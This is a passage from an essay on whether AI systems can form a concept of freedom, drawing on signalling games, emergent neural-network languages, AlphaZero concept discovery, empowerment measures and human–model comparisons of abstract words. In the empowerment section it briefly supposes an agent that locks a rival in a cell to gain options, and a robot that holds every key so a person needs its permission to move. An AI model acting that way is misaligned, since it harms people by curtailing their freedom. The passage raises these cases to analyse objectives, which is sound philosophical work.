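The sender has four possible rules: red for open and blue for locked, the reverse, always red, or always blue. The receiver also has four, which makes sixteen combinations. In two of them, which Lewis called signalling systems, the receiver always does the right thing. Either the sender uses red for open and blue for locked, and the receiver walks on red and stays on blue, or both swap the colours. Two others always fail because the receiver reads the flags backwards. The remaining twelve succeed half the time, since one or both players ignore the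 information available.

Lewis assumed that the players reason about each other. As *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains, Brian Skyrms replaced this reasoning with natural selection or simple learning. In one version, the sender has an urn for each state of the gate, containing one red and one blue ball, and raises a flag of whatever colour she draws. The receiver has an urn for each colour of flag, containing one ball marked "walk" and one marked "stay". They succeed if, for example, the gate is open, she draws red and he draws "walk". Each then puts the ball back in its urn with another of the same kind, so the next time the gate is open, her chance of drawing red is two in three. For this simplest game, *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* reports a proof that such learning reaches a signalling system with probability 1. That guarantee does not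 extend to every game. If the gate were locked nine days in ten, a receiver who ignored the flags and always stayed would be right 90 per cent of the time, and the pair would gain little from a code.

Once the players have settled on a system, the red flag meets teleosemantics' conditions for being about the gate, since the receiver relies on it and the players kept using red for "open" because it worked. No outside reader has to supply the meaning. The meaning is very simple, though, and nothing in the game determines whether red means "the gate is open" or "walk to the gate".

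The payoffs also limit what the flags can come to mean. Suppose some of the open gates have a guard who could lock them but never does. The players would gain nothing from a separate signal for those gates, so the learning rule would not favor developing one. They might need one if the guards sometimes decided to lock the gates.

### Languages that neural networks invent

Researchers later used neural networks as the sender and receiver. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) dates the modern form of these experiments to 2017 and reports that, in early results, pairs of networks developed codes that worked but were often not compositional. In a compositional language, the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts, so someone who understands "open gate" and "locked door" can also understand "locked gate". *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*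 (2026) describes an early finding that networks with more compositional codes were no better at handling new cases, although new listeners learned those codes more easily. According to *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), a network with too much capacity can memorise its messages and do without compositional structure.

Recent experiments that use language models as players cannot show whether a concept would form without human language, because the models have already learned from human text. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained networks that received no human language. In one of their games, two agents saw the same ten photographs of celebrities' faces in different orders. The speaker chose one of 100 arbitrary symbols to single out a face, and the listener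 had to pick that face. Both received a reward if the listener was right. If the listener was wrong, it found out which face the speaker had meant. Agents took turns in each role, changed partners, and trained partly to imitate the speakers they had heard.

After two million rounds, listeners in populations of ten agents picked the right face about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Two agents shown the same scene chose the same symbol about 83 per cent of the time. Toquebiau and colleagues also trained populations in which half the agents only spoke and half only listened. Those listeners still succeeded about 89 per cent of the time, but the speakers agreed on a symbol only 14 per cent of the time. The listeners had learned to understand every speaker, though each used something close to a private language. Agents that would later have to speak had more reason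 to adopt the symbols they heard.

A shared language was also easier for newcomers to learn. In a similar game with colours, a new listener needed about 10,000 rounds on average to learn the least uniform languages and fewer than 5,000 to learn the most uniform ones.

To find out what the symbols stood for, Toquebiau and colleagues compared them with labels that people had given the photographs. The agents never saw these labels. The symbols tended to match groups of labels rather than single ones. Symbol 71 tended to go with faces that were smiling, young and blond, among other things, and symbol 93 with faces that were male, grey-haired and not young. This is good evidence that networks can develop a shared way of sorting things without being taught one, and that it can differ from ours. But the comparison could detect only features that people had labelled. If symbol 71 tracked some pattern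 of light that is common in portraits of young blond people, that pattern would not have shown up in the comparison.

The networks were also not fully isolated from people, because photographers chose whom to photograph, and young blond celebrities smile for cameras more often than prisoners do. More importantly for freedom, a symbol is useful in the game only for distinguishing pictures by how they look. Whether a person is free depends on what would happen if she tried to leave, which a portrait does not show. Agents would need a symbol for being free only in a world where they tried to leave places and sometimes failed.

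### Concepts extracted from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with the rules but no human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could still read many human chess concepts from its network. This suggests that some human concepts are so useful for winning at chess that another learner will arrive at them independently.

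In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be taught to another player, who can then use it to solve new problems. They assumed that AlphaZero's network represents each concept as a direction in its internal activations, given by a list of weights. Multiplying a position's activations by these weights and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

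AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and estimating how each will turn out. Schut and colleagues computed weights, as many of them zero as possible, that scored the continuation AlphaZero rated best above inferior ones at every step. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison.) They did not specify the resulting concept in advance.

Many of these directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the weaker version on some of those positions, tested it on others, and kept the concept only if it improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.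 This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than patterns from grandmasters' games could, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

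| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct solutions out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an opposing pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count this trades nine points for six, but it gave AlphaZero a lasting advantage. Schut and colleagues admit that they cannot say exactly what this puzzle has in common with the others that illustrate the same concept.

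The researchers call the result a proof of concept because only four grandmasters took part. They also acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. The experiment on the weaker network guarded against a similar problem by including random positions for comparison, but the grandmaster study had no such comparison. The human results are therefore suggestive, and the evidence that the concepts are real and useful comes mainly from the network that learned from them.

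This work makes it hard to argue that a useful concept must come from human words or labels, but it does not follow that a concept of freedom could arise in the same way. Chess has a definite result, and AlphaZero could discard any pattern that did not help it win. It might well learn to represent how many good moves a piece has, because such options help a player win. But removing its opponent's options would then be as useful to it as keeping its own.

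### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure of an agent's options that does not depend on any particular goal. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani motivate the measure by asking why people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no wine to open, and would rather be free than imprisoned. They suggest that it is generally better to be prepared. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) quotes a similar, earlier maxim by the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices".

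Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state it later senses. Let *A* be the action and *S* the later state. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the later state, measured in bits, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. Empowerment is the largest difference between them that any way of choosing actions could produce:

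*E* = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*)]

Suppose a man stands on one tile of a large floor. He can step north, south, east or west, or stay where he is, and he always knows which tile he is on. The five actions lead to five different tiles. If he chooses among them with equal probability, the uncertainty about where he will be is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Knowing his action removes all of that uncertainty, so his empowerment is about 2.32 bits. If someone locks him in a cell one tile wide, all five actions leave him in the same place, so his empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

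The subtraction matters when the man does not control the outcome. Suppose a guard ignores what he does and carries him to one of the five tiles at random. The uncertainty about where he will end up is still 2.32 bits, but knowing his action does not reduce it, so his empowerment is 2.32 − 2.32 = 0. The measure therefore captures control over what happens, not just the variety of possible outcomes.

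The value of empowerment depends on how many steps ahead it is calculated. Salge and colleagues point out that over a single step, a man in a locked room can have as much empowerment as one in an open field, provided that the walls are not right beside him. From the middle of a room three tiles by three, he can reach five tiles in one step, the same number as in the field. Over two steps, he can reach all nine tiles in the room, or 3.17 bits, whereas in the field he could reach thirteen, or 3.70 bits. If he has enough steps to reach every tile in his world from any starting point, his empowerment is the same everywhere and doesn't show which places leave him more options.

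Empowerment also depends on what he can sense. If the lights went out and he could not tell one tile from another, his empowerment would be zero even though every door was open. On most conceptions of freedom, he would be less likely to find the way out but just as free to leave.

### The door that is never locked

Now suppose the man on the tiles belongs to the kind master, who carries a key and could lock him into a single tile at any moment but never does. His five actions still take him to five different tiles, so his empowerment is 2.32 bits. If a new law freed him and the master threw away the key, he would go from unfreedom to freedom on Pettit's view, but his empowerment would still be 2.32 bits.

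The formula counts everything the slave could do, including things he will never do. The master's conduct enters only through the probabilities of what happens after each of the slave's actions, so options the master never uses are left out. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes this explicit for a person who shares a space with a robot. It defines the person's empowerment relative to the robot's policy, averaging over what the robot will do and leaving out what it could do under some other policy.

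A master who sometimes locks the slave in does lower the slave's empowerment. Suppose he does so at random half the time, and the slave must choose his step before finding out. Choosing among the four directions would give the slave two bits of control if he were never locked in, but half the time he goes nowhere, which leaves one bit. If the master locks him in only once in a hundred times, the figure is about 2.26 bits, and it returns to 2.32 as the chance approaches zero. Empowerment behaves much like the probabilistic measure of negative liberty that Carter and Kramer defend, and republicans would object to both for the same reason.

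A modeller could change the formula to assume that the master will do the worst thing in his power. The slave's score would then be zero, as Pettit would want. But critics of republicanism would point out that anyone standing near a stranger with a padlock would also score zero, unless the model included the chance of punishment. The new formula would also misjudge Andrea, who gave Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard. Bob can keep the cupboard shut all evening, so the formula would count her as having lost an option to his power. To match Pettit's verdict, the model would have to include the fact that Bob holds the keys on her instructions. A modeller could include such facts, but somebody would have to decide that they matter.

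### Counting options

Economists had already asked how to compare the freedom that different sets of options offer. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that three plausible assumptions imply that freedom should be measured by counting the options in a set. First, any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice. Second, two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. Third, adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more freedom.

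Suppose one person can become a baker or a clerk, and another can become a nurse or a driver. By the first assumption, someone who can become only a baker has as much freedom as someone who can become only a nurse. Adding "clerk" to both sets means that {baker, clerk} offers as much freedom as {nurse, clerk}. Likewise, {clerk} offers as much freedom as {driver}, and adding "nurse" to both means that {nurse, clerk} offers as much as {nurse, driver}. So the two people have equal freedom. Repeating such steps shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and that a larger set always offers more than a smaller one.

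On the tiled floor, this rule and empowerment rank situations in the same order, since a larger number has a larger logarithm. Unlike simple counting, empowerment can also handle actions with uncertain results. Both measures ignore what the options are like. A prisoner choosing among five identical cells has five options, or 2.32 bits, and so does a graduate choosing among five careers. A theorist could count the identical cells as one option, but deciding when two options are different enough to count separately requires a view about which differences matter to people, and neither measure supplies one.

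A count of options also leaves out the master's key, unless the theorist includes the master's permission in the description of each option. "Going to market" might then become "going to market if the master allows it", which would not be on the freed man's list, but the two lists would still be equally long.

### What separates the quantity from an ethical concept

Empowerment is close to what Carter asks for, a definition of freedom without evaluative words. An agent that had never read a sentence could in principle calculate it and use it to recognise locked rooms, dead ends and useful tools. If freedom were only the availability of options, such an agent could fairly be said to have a rudimentary concept of it. Hájíček (2006), in *Liberties in Nature. On Photons, Bugs and Chess Players*, gives an even thinner definition of a liberty, as a set of alternative possibilities under given conditions.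 He ascribes freedom even to bacteria and explicitly leaves morality aside.

Empowerment captures only part of MacCallum's formula. It represents *x*, the agent, and *z*, the states the agent can reach, but merges every possible obstacle, *y*, into one set of probabilities. A man trapped by a landslide and a man locked in by his employer both score zero, though only the second was confined by another person and, on Berlin's account, only he has lost political liberty. An agent that lived among others might learn to distinguish the two cases, because only the employer might respond to pleading. It might even learn to track who could lock it in, if those people were unpredictable enough to make this useful, and would then represent something like domination as a danger to plan around.

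Planning around a danger is different from thinking that nobody should be in another person's power. An agent built to maximise its own empowerment would leave an unlocked cell, and an observer might say it valued its freedom. But Salge and colleagues describe situations in which one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense. Such an agent might lock a rival in a cell to keep more of the floor to itself. Its objective includes no penalty for reducing the rival's empowerment from 2.32 bits to zero.

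Designers could instead reward a robot for keeping a person's empowerment high. The robot would then treat someone else's options as worth protecting, which is closer to an ethical concern for freedom. But it could take every key in the house without lowering the person's empowerment score, as long as it always opened the doors when she wanted to go through them. She would then need the robot's permission to move around her own home, even if it never refused.

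## Comparisons of how people and models represent abstract words

Psychologists disagree about how much physical experience and language each contribute to a person's concept of freedom. A child struggles against the straps of a pushchair long before she hears the word "freedom", and later hears it in arguments about bedtime, in history lessons and on the news. The disagreement matters for language models because they have processed a vast number of arguments about freedom but have never had a body.

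Psychologists usually ask how people "ground" abstract words, by which they mean roughly what Coelho Mollo and Millière call sensorimotor grounding, though many also include emotions and social interaction. This is distinct from referential grounding, so their findings do not settle whether a model's words refer to anything.

### How people learn abstract words

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people understand abstract matters through bodily metaphors. On their account, a child first forms concepts such as warmth, pushing and being inside something from her own sensations and movements, then uses them to think about things she cannot touch. Fuchs (2026), in *The experiential basis of concepts*, gives the examples that people speak of time as something that approaches and passes, connect justice with balance, and treat guilt as a kind of dirt. Freedom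 seems to fit the pattern too. People say that a prisoner gets out, a contract binds and a reform removes barriers, and these expressions seem to draw on the experience of physical restraint.

Brain imaging gives this theory some support. Hearing "lick", "pick" or "kick" activates different parts of the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, depending on whether the verb involves the mouth, arm or leg. According to one study that Fuchs cites, abstract uses of verbs, as in "to give a reason", activate the motor system as much as physical uses do.

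Fuchs also reports evidence against a purely sensorimotor account. In a 2010 review, Anjan Chatterjee pointed out that patients with damage to the motor cortex can still understand action verbs and metaphors about bodily movement. In healthy people, words such as "justice" and "freedom" were associated with activity in frontal and temporal areas that overlap with language networks, rather than in areas for movement or perception. Jeffrey Binder and colleagues analysed nearly 120 imaging studies and concluded that abstract meanings depend more on linguistic, emotional and social associations. The evidence from patients is probably the strongest. Someone who still understands "kick" after losing part of the motor cortex evidently did not need that part to do so, whereas activity seen in a brain scan may accompany understanding without contributing to it.

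The psychologist Anna Borghi and her colleagues give language and other people a larger role. *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics* (Utsumi, 2022) explains their theory that words are social tools. In this theory, people acquire abstract concepts largely through talk, and they understand an abstract word by re-enacting social experiences. A girl might learn "freedom" by protesting that her brother is allowed to stay out later and hearing her parents' reply. Pictures alone would not teach her the word. Utsumi observes that a film of a wedding conveys something about love, but "justice" and "democracy" are much harder to explain without language.

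Utsumi objects that Borghi's theory does not explain how talk gives an abstract word its meaning. He favours the view that language connects abstract words to concrete words, and concrete words to experience. Someone can understand "love" partly through "kiss", even if nobody has ever said "love" to her during a kiss. "Freedom" might likewise draw on "gate", "chain" and "passport".

To test this view, Utsumi built computer models that represented each word by a combination of text and images. One version gave an abstract word the images that people associate with it directly. Another derived the visual part from images of related concrete words, and it predicted human data about abstract words significantly better. The result shows that images of related concrete words carry useful information about abstract ones, but not that children learn abstract words this way. A model trained only on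 text could learn that "freedom" goes with "gate", but it would lack the visual information about gates that this method uses.

Reinboth and Farkaš (2022), in *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts*, combine the bodily and social accounts by describing two pathways for grounding concepts. The direct pathway runs through action, perception, emotion and sensations from inside the body, and the indirect one mainly through language and social interaction. They think that abstractness is a matter of degree, with "democracy" more abstract than "pain", and that even the most abstract concepts ultimately depend on an agent's own interaction with the world. A single word may also span much of this scale. Being free to leave a room is close to bodily experience, while most people know of freedom of contract only from being told about it.

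Fuchs reaches a similar position, starting from Lakoff and Johnson. He accepts that metaphor cannot explain everything and adds what he calls participatory sense-making, in which people work out meanings by interacting with each other. On his account, someone who understands "guilt" has a faint bodily sense of heaviness and also knows to expect reproach and perhaps reconciliation. Because this account allows different words to depend on different kinds of experience, it fits the imaging evidence better than bodily metaphor alone, but it is also harder to refute.

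Fuchs concludes that text from language models "always remains parasitic on" the sense-making of the people who wrote the training data. He is plainly right about where the text came from, but a child also gets her words from earlier speakers, so dependence on others cannot be the whole objection. Fuchs can answer that the child later takes part in the practices where people use those words, such as arguing with her parents until they let her stay out.

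### What people list when they hear an abstract noun

If experience shapes abstract concepts, traces of it should appear when people say what a word brings to mind. Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018) looked for these traces with a property-generation task in *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*. They gave 60 volunteers at Ulm University 50 German nouns each and asked for about four properties, situations or associations per noun, as spontaneously as possible. Ten people responded to each noun. The researchers dropped three ambiguous nouns and one that was too concrete, which left 296.

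Two trained coders then sorted the answers. For "sympathy", they would count "hug" as a sensorimotor feature, because a person does or feels it physically. They would count "friends" as a social situation and "joy" as an internal state or emotion. They would count "sun" as an association, because it is related to sympathy without describing it, and "karma" as another abstract concept. Harpaintner and colleagues combined the last two categories into one, called verbal association.

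| Kind of property | Average share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sensorimotor feature | 33.7% |
| Internal state or emotion | 32.5% |
| Verbal association | 26.0% |
| Social situation | 7.8% |

The two coders agreed on about 77 per cent of the answers, so another pair might have produced somewhat different shares. Harpaintner and colleagues still think the results are hard to reconcile with Allan Paivio's theory that people store abstract words only in verbal form, which would predict many more verbal associations. They acknowledge that a list cannot show how the brain represents a concept. Someone may write "hug" after "sympathy" because she remembers a hug, or because she has often read the two words together.

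The averages hide large differences between nouns. After removing ten outliers, Harpaintner and colleagues found three groups of nouns. In the largest, which included "observation" and "fitness", sensorimotor features made up about 46 per cent of the answers. Internal states were most common in the second group, which included "argument" and "nightmare". In the smallest group, which included "theory" and "dignity", about half the answers were verbal associations.

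Harpaintner and colleagues use "freedom" as an example in their introduction, suggesting that the word might bring back memories of the hippie movement of the 1960s, when a person felt free and perhaps a little rebellious while protesting with like-minded people. But their article gives no profile for "freedom", so it does not show whether people treat the word more like "argument" or more like "dignity". The nearest evidence is an earlier study they describe, by Lawrence Barsalou and Katja Wiemer-Hastings (2005), which included "freedom" among a small set of words. Participants mostly responded to abstract words with mental states and social aspects of situations, and to concrete words such as "car" with objects, places and behaviour.

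### The same task for language models

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave the Ulm task to 21 language models, ranging from small open models such as Gemma 3 4B to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used English translations of 293 of the nouns, asked for four properties per noun, and averaged the results over ten runs.

One of the 21 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted all the models' answers, including its own, into the four categories. It agreed with a human expert on 67 per cent of a test set, below the 77 per cent agreement between the two coders in Ulm. This lower agreement seems to have had little effect on the main result, because when a person recoded answers from three leading models, the models' average correlation with people changed by only about 0.01.

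The models listed substantially more verbal associations than the German participants did, and substantially fewer internal states and emotions. Their shares of sensorimotor and social properties were closer to the participants' shares. But a model could match people's overall shares and still assign properties to the wrong nouns, for example by listing many feelings for "theory" and few for "nightmare". Chlapanis and colleagues therefore also compared people and models noun by noun. For each of the four categories, they correlated a model's shares across the 293 nouns with people's shares, then averaged the results.

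A second experiment was based on work by Kelly and colleagues (2024), whose participants wrote clues to help a partner guess a word. This time, participants were told *not* to list whatever came to mind. The coding categories were also different, covering the kind of thing a word names, the thing's features, the situations in which it occurs, and people's thoughts and feelings.

A third experiment used ratings instead of lists. Models rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion, morality and time. Chlapanis and colleagues compared these ratings with ones that people had given in an earlier study.

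| Task | Words | Best model's correlation with people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| List what comes to mind | 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Write clues for a partner | 236 abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rate words on named dimensions | 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The article is inconsistent about two of these figures. One appendix gives the best result on the clue task as 0.36, which makes little difference. Another puts the ceiling for the rating task at 0.78 instead of 0.89, which matters more because, if 0.78 is right, the best models rate words almost as people do.

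### What a correlation of 0.37 means

A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's shares rose and fell exactly in step with people's from one noun to the next, and a correlation of 0 would mean no such tendency. Squaring 0.37 gives about 0.14, so people's shares account for roughly 14 per cent of the variation in the best model's shares.

If the shares followed a bell-shaped distribution, a model with a correlation of 0.37 would match people on which of two randomly chosen nouns has more feelings listed for it about 62 per cent of the time. Guessing would match them half the time, and a second group of people with a correlation of 0.97 would match them about 92 per cent of the time.

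The low correlation for feelings means that models and people list feelings for different nouns. This is a separate finding from models listing fewer feelings overall. A model that listed exactly half as many feelings as people did for every noun would still have a perfect correlation.

The human ceilings are correlations between the averages of two groups of people, and averaging removes much of the variation between individuals. About 30 people responded to each word in the clue study. By the standard formula that Chlapanis and colleagues use to relate individuals to groups, a ceiling of 0.91 implies a correlation of only about 0.25 between two individuals, and about 0.48 between one individual and the group. A typical person would therefore also fall well short of the ceiling. This makes the models' scores look less strange, but still not humanlike, because each model had the advantage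 of averaging over ten runs.

The ceiling of 0.97 is less secure, because Chlapanis and colleagues had to estimate it from published summaries. With ten people per noun, it would imply a correlation of nearly 0.8 between two individuals, which is hard to believe when each wrote only about four properties. The comparison with Ulm is also between German and English answers. The clue task still shows a large gap, and it has neither problem, because its ceiling came from individual responses and its instructions were in English.

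Chlapanis and colleagues found that models were closer to people on concrete words than on abstract ones, but a large gap remained. On the concrete words in the clue task, the best model scored 0.53, compared with a human ceiling of at least 0.92. Their description of the gap as specific to abstract concepts therefore seems too strong.

### Why models list associations instead of feelings

Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the excess of verbal associations to training. A network trained to predict text from the surrounding text mainly learns which words go together. If asked for four things that come to mind about freedom, it might produce "speech", "liberty", "rights" and "flag", which often appear near the word. By contrast, a person who has just finished her last exam might think first of relief.

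This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because text is also full of feelings. Memoirs describe the joy of release at length, so a text predictor should learn to associate freedom with joy too. The training that turns a predictor into an assistant may also play a part. If raters prefer neutral and informative answers, a model may learn to answer a question about a word as a reference book would. Chlapanis and colleagues did not compare text predictors with the assistants built from them, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. They did find that models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people, but this could be because the companies trained on similar text or because they rewarded similar answers.

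Larger models were not reliably better at listing properties the way people do. Llama 3.1 scored 0.28 with 8 billion parameters and about 0.37 with 70 billion, which ranked first among the 21 models. But Gemma 3 scored 0.27 with 4 billion parameters, 0.29 with 12 billion, and 0.20 with 27 billion, which ranked last. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifteenth.

Size made much more difference to the ratings. The average correlation between Gemma 3's ratings and people's rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and then to 0.71 as the model grew. Much of the gain came from judgements about colour, taste and other sensory qualities, on which the smallest version's ratings had been slightly negatively correlated with people's. Every model's ratings of emotion, morality and social content were fairly close to people's. The models' ratings therefore reflect which words people connect with emotion, but the models leave out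 emotion when they generate their own lists.

### Which kinds of rating models get right

Earlier models showed a different weakness, in matching how people relate words to the senses and movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Some ratings did not refer directly to the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, or how easy it is to imagine what it names. Others covered six senses and five parts of the body. For example, people rated how far they experience "justice" by hearing, or through actions of the hand and arm.

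The models came closest to people on the first kind of dimension. The researchers also tested whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's less closely than another person's ratings did. In 16 of 28 comparisons on these dimensions, they found no credible evidence that the model's match was worse. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. The pattern remained when they controlled for how concrete the words were, so it did not arise only because some words name things people can touch.

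GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, outperformed the text-only GPT-3.5 most on dimensions that people associate with vision. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images helped, and found a similar but weaker pattern for Gemini and PaLM. They admit that the effect of images is hard to isolate because the companies disclose little about how they trained these models.

The newer models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested did much better on sensory ratings. Gemini 3 Flash's sensory ratings correlated with people's at 0.89, but its movement ratings correlated at only 0.19, so the weakness on movement has persisted in at least some models. That weakness may matter less for "freedom" than for "kick", though Lakoff and Johnson would expect it to matter for both.

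The wording of these tasks affects what they measure. Xu and colleagues asked the models how exciting *human beings* think each word is. A model could answer well using information about people alone. High agreement on such ratings is good evidence that text contains information about how people feel about words, but it does not show that the model feels anything about them.

Chlapanis and colleagues also searched two Gemma models for patterns of activity that matched the human ratings. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate patterns, only a few of which are active at any moment. For most dimensions, the best-matching pattern correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. When the researchers strengthened a pattern linked to social ratings, the smaller model listed more social properties. The patterns also responded to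 some unrelated words, and the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory. Still, it suggests that the models contain information about emotion and social life even when it does not appear in their lists.

### Human-like structure from text prediction

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that had been trained only to predict text, with no further training as assistants. They gave the models a reverse dictionary task, which involves reading a description and supplying the word. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to "moon". Each model first saw a few other descriptions with their correct words to learn the format.

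LLaMA3-70B gave the exact word for a description about 80 per cent of the time after seeing one example of a description paired with its word, and about 89 per cent of the time after seeing 24. To find out whether the model was just copying, the researchers sometimes paired a description with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters, and then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word.

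They then recorded the model's internal activity for each description and measured how similar the activity was for different concepts. This gave them a map of which concepts the model treated as close together. The map stayed much the same whichever examples the model had seen, and it matched several kinds of human judgement:

- In a standard set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the model's similarities had a correlation of 0.78 with people's. An older method, which gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.46.
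- The model's map put objects in the categories that people use, such as animals and food, about 91 per cent of the time.
- When people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out, the map predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and an estimated maximum of 68 per cent. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

The researchers see this as support for Piantadosi and Hill's view that a concept's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts. But most of the comparisons with people involved objects such as animals, vehicles and clothes. Ningyu Xu and colleagues say abstract concepts still need systematic study, so their results do not show that a model's concept of freedom relates to similar concepts the way a person's does.

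They add that models do not necessarily use these representations when they produce ordinary text. This would help explain why a model can have an orderly map of concepts and still give unusual lists.

### Why the results are compatible

Differences between the tasks may explain why models resemble people at 0.76 or 0.78 in some studies and at 0.37 in another. When someone asks a model how strongly "freedom" relates to human emotion, the relevant feature is already given, and the model only has to supply a number. When someone asks what comes to mind, the model has to choose four things from everything people have written about freedom. A model could therefore rate a feature accurately but not mention it when asked the open question.

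The reverse dictionary task also narrows the choice, because the description has only one correct answer. It also concerns a different kind of word. A hawk is more like an eagle than a canoe because of facts that many texts describe similarly, but there is no comparable agreement about whether freedom is more like power or safety.

These studies support three separate claims. Models encode a good deal of information about how people experience words, they organise at least concrete concepts much as people do, and they differ from people in what they mention about a word. These results are compatible, but quoting only one of them could make models look either very human or hardly human at all.

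### Whether the difference shows a lack of understanding

On a strong bodily theory, a model that has never moved or felt anything lacks part of the concept of freedom, however well it uses the word, and its unusual lists would be a sign of this. But the patients who understood "kick" after damage to the motor cortex are evidence against the strongest versions of that theory. So are people blind from birth, who can know and reason about much of what others say about colour, although Ningyu Xu and colleagues note that their knowledge of it differs markedly from that of sighted people. It seems better to say that they understand colour words differently, and in some respects less fully, than that they do not understand them.

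People who understand a word equally well can also give very different lists of words for it. A human-rights lawyer might respond to "freedom" with "assembly", "warrant", "appeal" and "detention", most of which a researcher coding the answers might class as verbal associations. The students in Ulm gave many verbal associations for "dignity", but that does not suggest they did not know what dignity was.

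Qwen3 8B, a small open model, came second in resembling people on the listing task, far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. This is another reason to doubt that the task is a good measure of understanding, because Opus is far more capable and it is hard to believe that Qwen3 8B understands abstract words much better. Ningyu Xu and colleagues found that the more a model's map of concepts resembled LLaMA3-70B's, the better it tended to do on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. They compared models with another model rather than with people, but their result suggests that how a system relates concepts to one another is a better indicator of its understanding than which words it mentions first.

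The gap between people and models would be evidence that models don't understand the word if they also misused it, for example by inferring that a slave is free because he is content. Listing properties and rating words would not reveal that kind of mistake.

The shortage of feelings in the models' lists is not good evidence about their values, because mentioning an emotion is different from having one. On Scheffler's account, a person who values freedom is liable to feel angry or relieved when it is at stake, but that person may not mention those feelings in a list. An actor preparing to play a prisoner could list more feelings about freedom than an actual prisoner, who might write down only the name of his street. Developers could probably remove much of the difference between the models' lists and the students' by training a model on the students' answers. The model would then write "relief"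 after "freedom" about as often as the students did, but this would not teach it to object when someone asked for help locking a tenant in.

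## Studies of moral concepts inside language models

Some researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, rather than outputs such as lists and ratings. They look for patterns in the activations that vary with moral themes such as liberty. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to use those numbers to make one distinction.

### How a linear probe finds a direction

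A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every piece of the text. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on three small open models. The smallest has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each list.

To train a probe for liberty, a researcher needs matched pairs of sentences, such as "The landlord locked his tenants in at night" and "The landlord swept his hallway at night". She feeds each sentence to the model, records the activations at one layer and averages them over the sentence, which leaves 2,048 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe classifies the sentence as one about liberty. The weights start out arbitrary, and a training procedure adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the probe's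 mistakes. The model's parameters stay fixed. Finally, the researcher tries the probe on new sentences.

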